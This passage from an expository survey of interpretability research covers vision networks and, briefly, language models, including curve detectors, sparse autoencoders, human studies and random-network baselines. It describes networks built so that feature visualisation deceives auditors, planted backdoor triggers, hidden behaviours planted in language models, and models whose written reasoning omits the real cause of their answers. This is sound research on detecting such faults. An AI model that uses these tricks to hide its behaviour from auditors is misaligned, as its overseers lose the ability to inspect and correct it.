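The group of units that researchers have studied most thoroughly is in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a convolutional network with 6.8 million weights. Researchers trained the network only to classify ImageNet pictures, but ten units in one of its early layers, called 3b, respond to curved lines, each most strongly to a different orientation.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied one of these units in detail. They wanted to show that it responds to curves themselves, whatever their colour, texture or radius, and has no unrelated second function. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when they optimised the images to differ from one another.

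Many of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers traced its input back one layer, calculating each earlier unit's contribution as its activation times the weight of its connection to the later unit. In the clock pictures, the largest contributions came from parts that made up a curve, such as the rim.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the unit's activations. Patches with clear curves of the right orientation tended to activate it strongly, and patches with imperfect curves activated it less. Together, these two groups accounted for 55% of its average activation. The team attributes the rest to noise and to faint curves that he missed, some of which became visible when the team traced the unit's input. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on one labeller,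 who was also an author. Because 45% of the activation came from other patches, the labels alone are fairly weak evidence that the unit has no second function.

Drawn curves provide better evidence, because the researchers could choose the orientation and radius. Some simple drawings activated the unit 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour made little difference. The activation rose as the researchers gradually rounded an angle into an arc. The drawings also showed a weakness in the unit, since barely visible changes to a curve could change its activation by several standard deviations.

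Curve detectors appear in four consecutive layers. Those in the layer before 3b also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but the 3b detectors do not. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) uses the weights to show how the network builds the 3b units from earlier units that respond to lines and edges. In a simplified version, a detector for the top of an arch would have positive weights for a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right.

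They then used the same ideas to set the weights of a small network by hand. Its artificial curve units responded much like the learned ones to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. This meets the standard of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues proposed, because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to build something that works. The comparison uses drawings, so it is weaker evidence about curves in photographs, which are much harder to detect.

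A drawn curve comes close to having a specification, which made these units easier to test. An equation determines where the line goes, and a program can generate any number of examples, each with a known right answer. Nobody can do that for "pedestrian", so a pedestrian unit would be hard to test as thoroughly. InceptionV1 also has roughly 7,000 units, and the others may not be as orderly as these ten.

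### Networks built to mislead

Curve detectors passed several tests besides feature visualisation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show why such tests are necessary. They built networks that behave normally on photographs but whose visualisations show whatever the designer wants.

One of their examples starts with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The researchers train an extra unit E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of the visualisation process. This is easy because the computed images look so unlike photographs. Three more units then combine these signals:

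B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large number, say 100. For a photograph, E = 1. If the photograph gives F = 5 and D = 3, then B = 0 and C = 5, so A responds exactly as the feather unit would. During feature visualisation, E = 0, so C = 0 and A = D. The search therefore produces an image of a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in photographs.

When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace the doughnut with an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. A second method made the visualisations of all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy. Computed images activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so instead of using the extra classifier, the researchers added filters that respond only to the stronger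 activations.

A company could in theory use these tricks to hide a network's behaviour from a regulator who relies on feature visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will ever be realistic. They mainly wanted to show that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

They also looked for this mismatch in an ordinary InceptionV1. For each class, they compared the activations produced by photographs with those produced by the class's visualisation, layer by layer. A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means it is no closer to them than photographs of a different class are. The score was near 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, then rose.

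This is a good reason to doubt that the image computed for a whole class shows how the network recognises that class. We would expect some difference in the earliest layers, where the image's odd colours and textures matter most, but Geirhos and colleagues also found it in middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects. However, the check covers only class units in one network, and such images may well be more reliable for curve units a few layers from the input.

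### What the strongest image leaves open

Even a perfect visualisation shows only where a unit's activation is highest. Suppose a user also knows where it is lowest, along with both values. Two units could still have the same extremes and behave differently in between:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both units activate least at (0, 0) and most at (1, 1), so their visualisations would be identical. But the input (1, 0) nearly maximises one and hardly activates the other.

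Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A user who knows only the lowest and highest activation can guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the images that produce these two extremes guarantees a smaller maximum error. No such method even guarantees that the user can tell whether a new picture's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. Of the types of function they studied, only the simplest are exceptions, such as a constant or a straight line with a single input.

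Like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about saliency maps, this one concerns the worst case. Someone who also looks at photographs that moderately activate the unit has information that the theorem assumes they lack. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest what a unit does and other methods to confirm it. Cammarata and colleagues had largely worked this way.

### Units with several meanings

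Some units, called polysemantic, are hard to describe simply even when feature visualisation works. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. If a pedestrian classifier relied on this unit, an engineer who saw that it was active couldn't tell from that alone whether the picture contained a cat or a car.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022. It proposes that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the representation, that is, a combination of activations across units. Two units can represent three features in this way:

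- Wheel: (1, 0)
- Face: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Leaf: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the picture contains only a wheel, the representation is (1, 0). Its dot product with each feature's direction is 1 for "wheel" and −0.5 for the other two, which a ReLU turns into 0. Each feature is therefore readable when it is the only one present. When a wheel and a face appear together, the representation is (0.5, 0.87), and both features have a dot product of 0.5 instead of 1. This arrangement works well if features rarely occur together, but the second unit helps represent both faces and leaves.

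*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic units as a significant barrier to tracing the rest of InceptionV1 the way researchers had traced curves. It re-examines the network's early layers with a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a direction. If h is the list of activations for one patch of the picture, the autoencoder first computes a strength for every entry:

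z = max(0, Wh + b)

W and b are weights that the autoencoder learns. In the "top-k" version, it then keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Finally, it multiplies each remaining strength by its entry's direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

ĥ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make the squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible.

Suppose h = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With strengths 3, 4 and 5 and k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the third entry, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) reproduces h. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for "wheel", the autoencoder has replaced two activations that meant little on their own with one that a person can name.

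Real dictionaries are much larger. To compare vision transformers, Colin and colleagues trained autoencoders with k = 38 on about 1.28 million ImageNet images. For networks with 768 activations per patch, the dictionary had 7,680 entries. The autoencoders captured 71% to 90% of the variance in the representations, depending on the network. The remaining variance matters to an engineer because the classifier could rely on something the dictionary leaves out.

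A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so it can find features that nobody listed in advance. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found a feature in DINOv2 that is active in the shadows of dogs, another that responds to barbers but not their customers, and a third that is active along the edges of petals. They suggest that the network might use the shadows to judge depth. These are selected examples from a dictionary of 16,000 features, and they don't rule out that an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights would also find features that could be given appealing names.

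### Different dictionaries from different runs

Training a sparse autoencoder is itself underspecified, because many dictionaries can reproduce the same representations about equally well. Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds, matched the entries of the resulting dictionaries as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a top-k autoencoder on DINOv2, the average was 0.542. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in the other.

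An average of about 0.5 could mean that half of the features survive and the other half are new, as Fel and colleagues assume as a first approximation, or that every direction has turned by about 57 degrees. Colin and colleagues' counts help a little to distinguish these cases. About half of the features in CLIP and DINOv3, but 84% in DINOv2, had a similarity above 0.5 to some feature from a second run. This test is more lenient because several features can match the same one, so DINOv2's higher figure doesn't contradict Fel and colleagues' result.

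To make dictionaries more stable, Fel and colleagues restrict where the directions can point. Their archetypal autoencoder builds each direction as a weighted average of real data:

dᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼcⱼ

The weights uᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1 for each entry. Ideally, the points cⱼ would be all the representations in the training set, but that would take far too many weights, so the researchers group similar representations and use the centres of 32,000 groups. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction, because averages of the centres can't produce every useful direction.

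The relaxed version raised stability from 0.542 to 0.927 and captured almost the same share of the variance (89.3%, compared with 89.5%). An older method was equally stable but captured only 55%.

A dictionary that never changes would score 1 for stability, even if it were inaccurate. Some of the improvement may also come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, the weights uᵢⱼ always start at the same values, so runs that share the same centres start from the same dictionary. Agreement between such runs is therefore weaker evidence that the features are really there, though the shared starting point doesn't make the features wrong.

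Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the features were correct, using collages whose contents they knew. Each collage showed four objects from a set of 9 to 20, such as gems. For each object, they found the dictionary entry that best indicated whether it was present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 95% for the archetypal version, 94% for the relaxed version and 81% for a standard top-k autoencoder. The 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set. The archetypal autoencoders clearly do better, at least when the correct features are separate objects pasted into an image.

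### Testing whether people understand a feature

People may still be unable to interpret a stable feature. Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how well people could interpret units of InceptionV1. They showed participants images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Computed images helped participants choose correctly, but strongly activating photographs helped more.

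*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended this test to nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units. The networks ranged from InceptionV1 to one with 89 million weights, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and no newer network did better than InceptionV1. People did not find the units of larger networks easier to understand, as they might have if those networks had more room to give each feature its own unit. Computed images were again less helpful than photographs.

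In these trials, the two new photographs were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested two networks with less extreme photographs, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which made the choice slightly harder. People did much worse than before when the examples were photographs, and their performance fell close to chance when the examples were computed images. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' theorem, since people who had seen what a unit responds to most had learned little about how it responds to anything else.

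Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which should reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. If the test measured only how well people understood what the unit responds to, participants would have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

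People probably worked by elimination. If the weakly activating examples show corn and one of the new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is the better guess. This advantage differs between networks, which makes them harder to compare. In Zimmermann and colleagues' study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The ranking reverses when the new baselines are subtracted, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 26 to 27 points above its own.

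The reversal is uncertain because the new gap is only three or four points, about as large as the sampling error in the baselines. The safer conclusion is that networks can't be ranked by their raw scores on this test.

### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and chose the ones that contributed most to each network's classification of 559 ImageNet pictures. Participants saw a computed image of the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it was active. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Another group described the feature in a few words.

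A click's score, called localisability, depends on how the heatmap value at that point ranks among all the pixels. A click on a pixel with the heatmap's average value scores 50, and a click on the highest value scores 100. If the average value ranks above 70% of the pixels and the clicked value above 85%, the click ranks halfway between the average and the highest value and scores 75. One measure of the descriptions uses CLIP to compare the words with the parts of the photographs that activated the feature, and the chance score is 0.19. Another measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

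The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. ViT-S and ViT-B are transformers trained with class labels, and the other four are pretrained models about the same size as ViT-B.

| Network | Localisability | Match between description and images | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
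| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

On both tasks, people understood ViT-B's features better than those of any of the four pretrained models. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which ranked last in localisability and agreement, so a feature can seem clear to people who have misunderstood it.

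The size of the gap depends on the heatmaps, and these are explanations that could be wrong. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The test used ImageNet pictures and features that matter for ImageNet's classes, which may favour networks trained with class labels.

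### What goes with understandable features

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that might explain the differences. The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's heatmap is, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localisability and 0.99 with the match between descriptions and images. Networks that group objects into broad categories as people do also tended to have more understandable features. Accuracy on ImageNet did not correlate significantly with any of the measures.

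Six networks are too few to establish much of this. With six points and the test the researchers used, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The correlation was −0.48 between ImageNet accuracy and localisability, and −0.77 between accuracy at outlining objects and the match between descriptions and images. Neither is significant, but they are poor evidence that capability and interpretability are unrelated. The researchers also tested many properties, so one or two could have reached significance by chance. They acknowledge that six networks make it hard to separate properties that vary together.

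Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among individual units and found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation is and how well people understand it. The two studies differ in their networks, tasks and use of autoencoders, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the link needs testing on more networks.

DINOv3's result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train networks to be interpretable. It scored almost 9 points above DINOv2 in localisability, perhaps because of its extra loss on patch representations. The two models differ in other ways too, so testing whether the loss caused the improvement would require training the same network with and without it.

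### Useful features that are foreign to people

Colin and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may owe some of their ability to "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to people. Such features would be "alien concepts" of the kind that Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimistic conjecture has to rule out. The suggestion is plausible, since networks can tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph by cues that eye doctors didn't know about.

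However, low scores on these tasks have more ordinary explanations. The autoencoder may have failed to separate two familiar features, leaving a mixture that nobody could describe. A feature that responds to a whole scene, such as "indoors", may be easy to name but hard to point to in an image. Participants also had only a few images and no training. A layperson shown nine X-rays with ground-glass opacity would probably describe it badly too.

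Researchers could test whether a feature is merely unfamiliar or truly foreign by training people to recognise it, with feedback, and then testing them on new pictures. If they improved, the feature would be unfamiliar but learnable. If they didn't, and different autoencoders kept finding the same feature, it would be a better candidate for being truly foreign.

The curve detectors show that a unit can be better than a person at detecting a feature the person already understands. Cammarata missed some faint curves that the unit responded to, but he could see them once the team had traced its input. He already had the concept and needed help only to find the examples. An engineer who finds an unnamed feature that raises the pedestrian score may not have a concept for it. She can measure how much the feature affects the score, but she can't decide whether a pedestrian classifier ought to use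 it until someone works out what it responds to.

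## How to tell whether an explanation is correct

Suppose someone concludes that an unnamed feature in a pedestrian classifier responds to knees. An engineer would naturally check whether this makes sense. Pedestrians have knees, so she accepts the explanation and thinks better of the network too. If the answer had been "wet asphalt", she could have blamed either the network or the explanation. Nobody has written down which evidence the classifier should use, so she compares the explanation with her own idea of the right evidence, which tests only whether the explanation is plausible.

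*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label from those that influence the network's prediction. An explanation could match either set, but a faithful one has to identify the features that influence the prediction, even if they are a shortcut.

Automatic scores don't remove the difficulty of telling whether an explanation is correct. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that established interpretability measures for a vision model's sparse autoencoder features correlated neither with one another nor with a score the researchers had validated in a user study.

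Researchers can test an explanation method by building a case whose answer they already know. They either plant a fault in a network and see whether the method reveals it, or run the method on a network that contains nothing to find.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an explanation would alert an engineer to a spurious signal she has no reason to suspect. For example, the network she receives might detect knee arthritis by a hospital's tag on the X-ray. The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

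To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, and normal if, for every signal and class, fewer than 10% switched.

They then compared saliency maps with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the scores for plain gradient maps and the tag:

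| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Reliant and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they resembled the ideal map nearly as much when the network ignored the tag. For dogs, the resemblance was slightly closer when the network ignored it. An engineer who suspects that a network relies on the tag therefore can't confirm it from the map alone. A better test is to add the tag to some images and see whether the output changes, which is how the researchers checked their networks.

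An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may have only untagged images, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her to the shortcut. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the shortcut may well have changed the maps. The change would help her only if she had a normal network for comparison and knew how much the maps of two normal networks usually differ.

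All the saliency methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. When the user tested for each signal by name, concept activation vectors detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the user tested only ordinary concepts, the rankings from the reliant and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. With no explanation, the median rating for the network that relied on a shortcut was 4, with or without the warning. Among people without the warning, it fell to 3 with each of the three explanations tested: saliency maps, concept vectors and a list of the most influential training images. It fell to 2 only when people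 had both concept vectors and the warning.

Adebayo and colleagues say that no method was effective without the warning. This is slightly harsh, since they report the fall in ratings from 4 to 3 as statistically significant. But 3 is only the middle of the scale, and people who saw the influential training images also gave the normal network a 3, so that explanation seems to have made them warier in general. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of method on this task, but even if a method's output contains evidence of a shortcut, a person still has to notice it.

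### Triggers planted in an ImageNet network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults that an ordinary test set would not reveal. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 so that each of 12 triggers would produce a particular wrong answer:

| Trigger type | Example | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley face gives "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
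| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally | A fork gives "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

The first test used an easy version of the task, in which 16 saliency methods had to locate a patch already present in the images. Most struggled to do this better than a simple edge detector.

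Nine other methods looked for the triggers without any such images, by computing or searching for pictures that cause the wrong answer. For each method, 100 people looked at its pictures and picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People who used the best single method were right 49% of the time, and no method worked for triggers that were styles. The form of feature visualisation that Olah and colleagues favoured, which adjusts coarse and fine patterns, showed no convincing success. Pictures of the internal units most closely tied to the wrong answer helped less than pictures computed for the answer itself.

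*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) describes a follow-up contest on the same network. One entry beat the 49% record. The organisers had also planted four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two of the five entries identified all four. Style triggers remained hard to identify.

Both of these entries compared the network with a clean one to isolate what the planting had changed. That is a big advantage, but an engineer whose network picked up a shortcut in its original training wouldn't have a clean network to compare it with. She could train another network on the same pictures, but it might learn the same shortcut.

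### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the model's answer, and they chose triggers that any member of the public would recognise. The cue that reveals a person's sex in a retinal photograph is neither linked that strongly to the answer nor recognisable to the public.

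But planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. A person has no reason to connect cicadas with forks, but might guess that a wolf classifier uses snow, which would appear in many of the available pictures. A method that scores well on planted faults may therefore still miss natural ones, and a low score doesn't show that a method is useless.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested whether an automated investigator could identify hidden behaviours planted in language models, and found that success depended partly on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with one planting procedure and 22.2% with another. Tools that read the model's activations helped in some settings but did worse than the best tools that used only the model's text.

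In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested similar tools on behaviours nobody had planted. Their system looks for unexpected answers from a language model, edits the prompt and measures what changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts.

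A second language model then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading Gemma's activations, including sparse autoencoders, than without them, although all three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

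This is a serious warning about relying on planted faults, but it concerns text, and the tools could only read activations. The researchers excluded methods that alter the network because these could reveal the answer directly.

Recent work on images has made planted faults more varied. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides 130 vision models that have been made to rely on particular visual attributes. These planted reliances are of 18 kinds, and their strength can be adjusted. An automated agent tests the models and revises its hypotheses when experiments contradict them. It also found previously unreported reliances in ordinary pretrained models.

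*Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%. As a network relies more on the shortcut, a faithful method should give the real concepts less weight. One existing method, which approximates a trained network with named concepts, tended to do the opposite on celebrity photographs (correlation −0.84). Its weights jumped at the 100% rate, so that one point may account for much of the correlation. On a second dataset, the correlation was −0.28, which was not significant.

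*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested its method on natural shortcuts that earlier researchers had reported in seven ImageNet classes. For example, graffiti often appears in images of the class "freight car". The method found the relevant internal feature each time, and removing that one feature reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut nearly as well as an existing repair. But the researchers knew which cue to look for and started from an image that contained it, so the result doesn't show that the method would reveal a shortcut nobody suspects.

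### Networks with nothing to find

An explanation method can also fail by finding something that isn't there. The weight-randomisation tests for saliency maps check for this failure, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea to other methods. Its main example uses BERT, an early language model, with entirely random weights. A probe on this network could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

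In a larger version, the paper compares probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none beat the probes on the random copies by a statistically significant amount. This can happen because a random network still turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different lists of numbers, and a probe can learn which list goes with which kind of review. A random vision network would also separate dark pictures from bright ones, so a probe for "night" might do well on it.

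The comparison yields a p-value, which measures how easily random networks could produce such a good result:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

Suppose the engineer's wheelchair probe scores 95% on the pedestrian classifier, and she repeats the procedure on 20 random networks. If none reaches 95%, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, p = 4/21, or about 0.19. In the second case, the trained network may still represent wheelchairs, but the probe's score isn't good evidence that it learned to do so in training.

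A researcher who compares a trained network with a randomised one has to decide which layers to randomise. Randomising only the last few tests whether those layers add anything to what the earlier ones supply. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar test on a language model, using a probe that predicts where places are on a map. With the trained word representations kept and all later layers randomised, the probe still explained about 38% of the variation in the coordinates.

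### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures into four types, which need different remedies. The examples here use the pedestrian classifier.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A feature seems important only because of the 200 pictures someone happened to use | More data, repeated runs, and corrections for testing many features |
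| Misspecification | The explanation has to be a weighted sum of named concepts, and even the best sum predicts the scores badly | Reporting the remaining error and allowing other forms of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Questions on which they disagree, or a narrower set of allowed explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe detects wheelchairs, and someone reports that the classifier uses them | Random networks for comparison, and direct tests of use |

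Fixing one failure can leave the others in place. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses estimation error with a statistical procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features selected. In one example, the procedure selected 129 features with the limit set at 10%. But it tests features against labelled data, so a feature could pass even if it had no effect on the network's output.

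### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if the available observations fit only one value of it. Take two lines of arithmetic:

a + b = 10

a − b = 4

The upper line alone doesn't determine a, because 7 + 3 and 6 + 4 fit it equally well, and measuring the sum more precisely would not help. With the lower line as well, only a = 7 and b = 3 fit.

To apply this to explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation e as a simpler model that answers questions about the network, such as "what would the score be if this unit were off?" Its error is

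L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed candidates has the lowest error. For the original cow and camel photographs, "it uses the shape" and "it uses the sand" both have zero error, so neither is identifiable. The paper calls this underspecification, and at least one of the explanations may be false.

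Overdetermination is a different problem, in which the network really contains several causes and each is sufficient. Suppose units A and B both switch on exactly when a person is in the picture, and the classifier outputs "pedestrian" if either is on. An engineer who switches off B sees no change and concludes that A alone causes the output. A colleague who switches off A concludes that B alone does. Each has found a real cause and wrongly dismissed the other. A preference for short explanations doesn't help, because the two explanations are equally short.

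The engineers can decide between the explanations by forcing units on. If they force A on for a picture of an empty road, the classifier outputs "pedestrian", which the B-only explanation does not predict. Forcing B on refutes the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units. In this example, the engineers already knew which two units to test. In a large network, backup routes may operate only for some pictures, and finding the interventions that expose them is an open problem.

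### Explanations for a purpose

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to help people answer the questions they have. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the classifier will miss people whose legs are behind a parked car. "It relies on legs" and "it relies on the contrast between legs and road" both predict that it will, so she doesn't need to choose between them. But they make different predictions about people in trousers the same grey as the road, so she would have to choose if she also wanted to know about those people.

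Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic approach as one of six orientations in research on networks' internal mechanisms, alongside an ambitious one that seeks complete understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side. It argues that people can choose their questions freely, but that how well an explanation answers the chosen questions is objective. Someone who believes that the network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm.

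*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests an explanation of a sparse autoencoder feature by having an evaluator use it to predict which of two new photographs activates the feature more. In one example, comparing the photographs that activated a feature most with those that activated it least suggested that the feature represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or whether the bird was flying. When the researchers increased the feature's activation and reconstructed the image, the tail became whiter, which indicated that the feature represented the tail's color.

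The pragmatic view seems right about what makes an explanation useful, but it doesn't solve the identifiability problem. Asking fewer questions can only make more explanations acceptable, and these may give different answers to a new question. A list of questions is also only a partial specification of a perceptual task.

### Written reasons from vision-language models

A user can get an explanation from a vision-language model without any special tool by asking why it answered "pedestrian". The model might reply that the image shows two legs below a dark coat. That description could be accurate even if the legs and coat did not lead the model to its answer.

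An engineer can hide the legs and ask the model again. If the answer changes, that is some evidence for the stated reason. If it doesn't, the head alone may also have been enough to produce the answer, so the engineer also needs to hide both together. Unusual pictures can expose a false reason more directly. If a model claims to have counted three stripes on one of Vo and colleagues' four-stripe logos, its claim doesn't match the picture.

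*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies of text models in which the models' written explanations often didn't match what they computed. Researchers commonly test for this by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and then removing it. If the model's answer changes but its written reasoning never mentioned the hint, the reasoning omitted a cause of the answer. Researchers could run an equivalent test on images by writing a suggested label in the corner of the photograph.

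Hints are planted faults, so they have the same limitation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a method for making self-explanations more faithful gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on more general questions. They also ran their own system on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and found many behaviours whose causes a reader couldn't easily predict from those steps.

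Training may help models explain their own answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their answers, and the models improved even on kinds of prompt that the training hadn't included. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. These experiments used text, though one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, also accepts images. Edits to images would be harder to interpret. An experimenter can replace one word in a prompt fairly cleanly, but if she covers someone's legs in an image, the cover itself may affect the answer, as with occlusion maps.

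## Interpretability and warranted trust

After checking an explanation of a classifier as carefully as she can, an engineer still has to decide whether to put the classifier in a car. People often cite this decision when they defend interpretability, arguing either that drivers won't trust a system nobody understands or that they shouldn't. These claims need different evidence, because a reassuring display might increase drivers' trust without making the car any safer, and drivers might not trust a car that is safe.

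### Trust contracts

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) separates trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. A person trusts a system if they believe it will behave in a certain way and accept the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy if it can behave that way. A trust contract specifies the behaviour and the conditions under which it is expected. For example, a driver might trust the pedestrian classifier to detect people on foot in daylight, but not to detect wheelchair users at dusk. Nobody can judge whether the classifier is trustworthy without knowing which contract applies.

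Overall accuracy can hide which contracts a model satisfies. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of daylight pictures and 10% of night pictures. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss, but someone who knows the pattern can rely on it by day. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar example to show how an explanation can make an unchanged model more useful. However, separate test scores for day and night would reveal the same pattern without an explanation.

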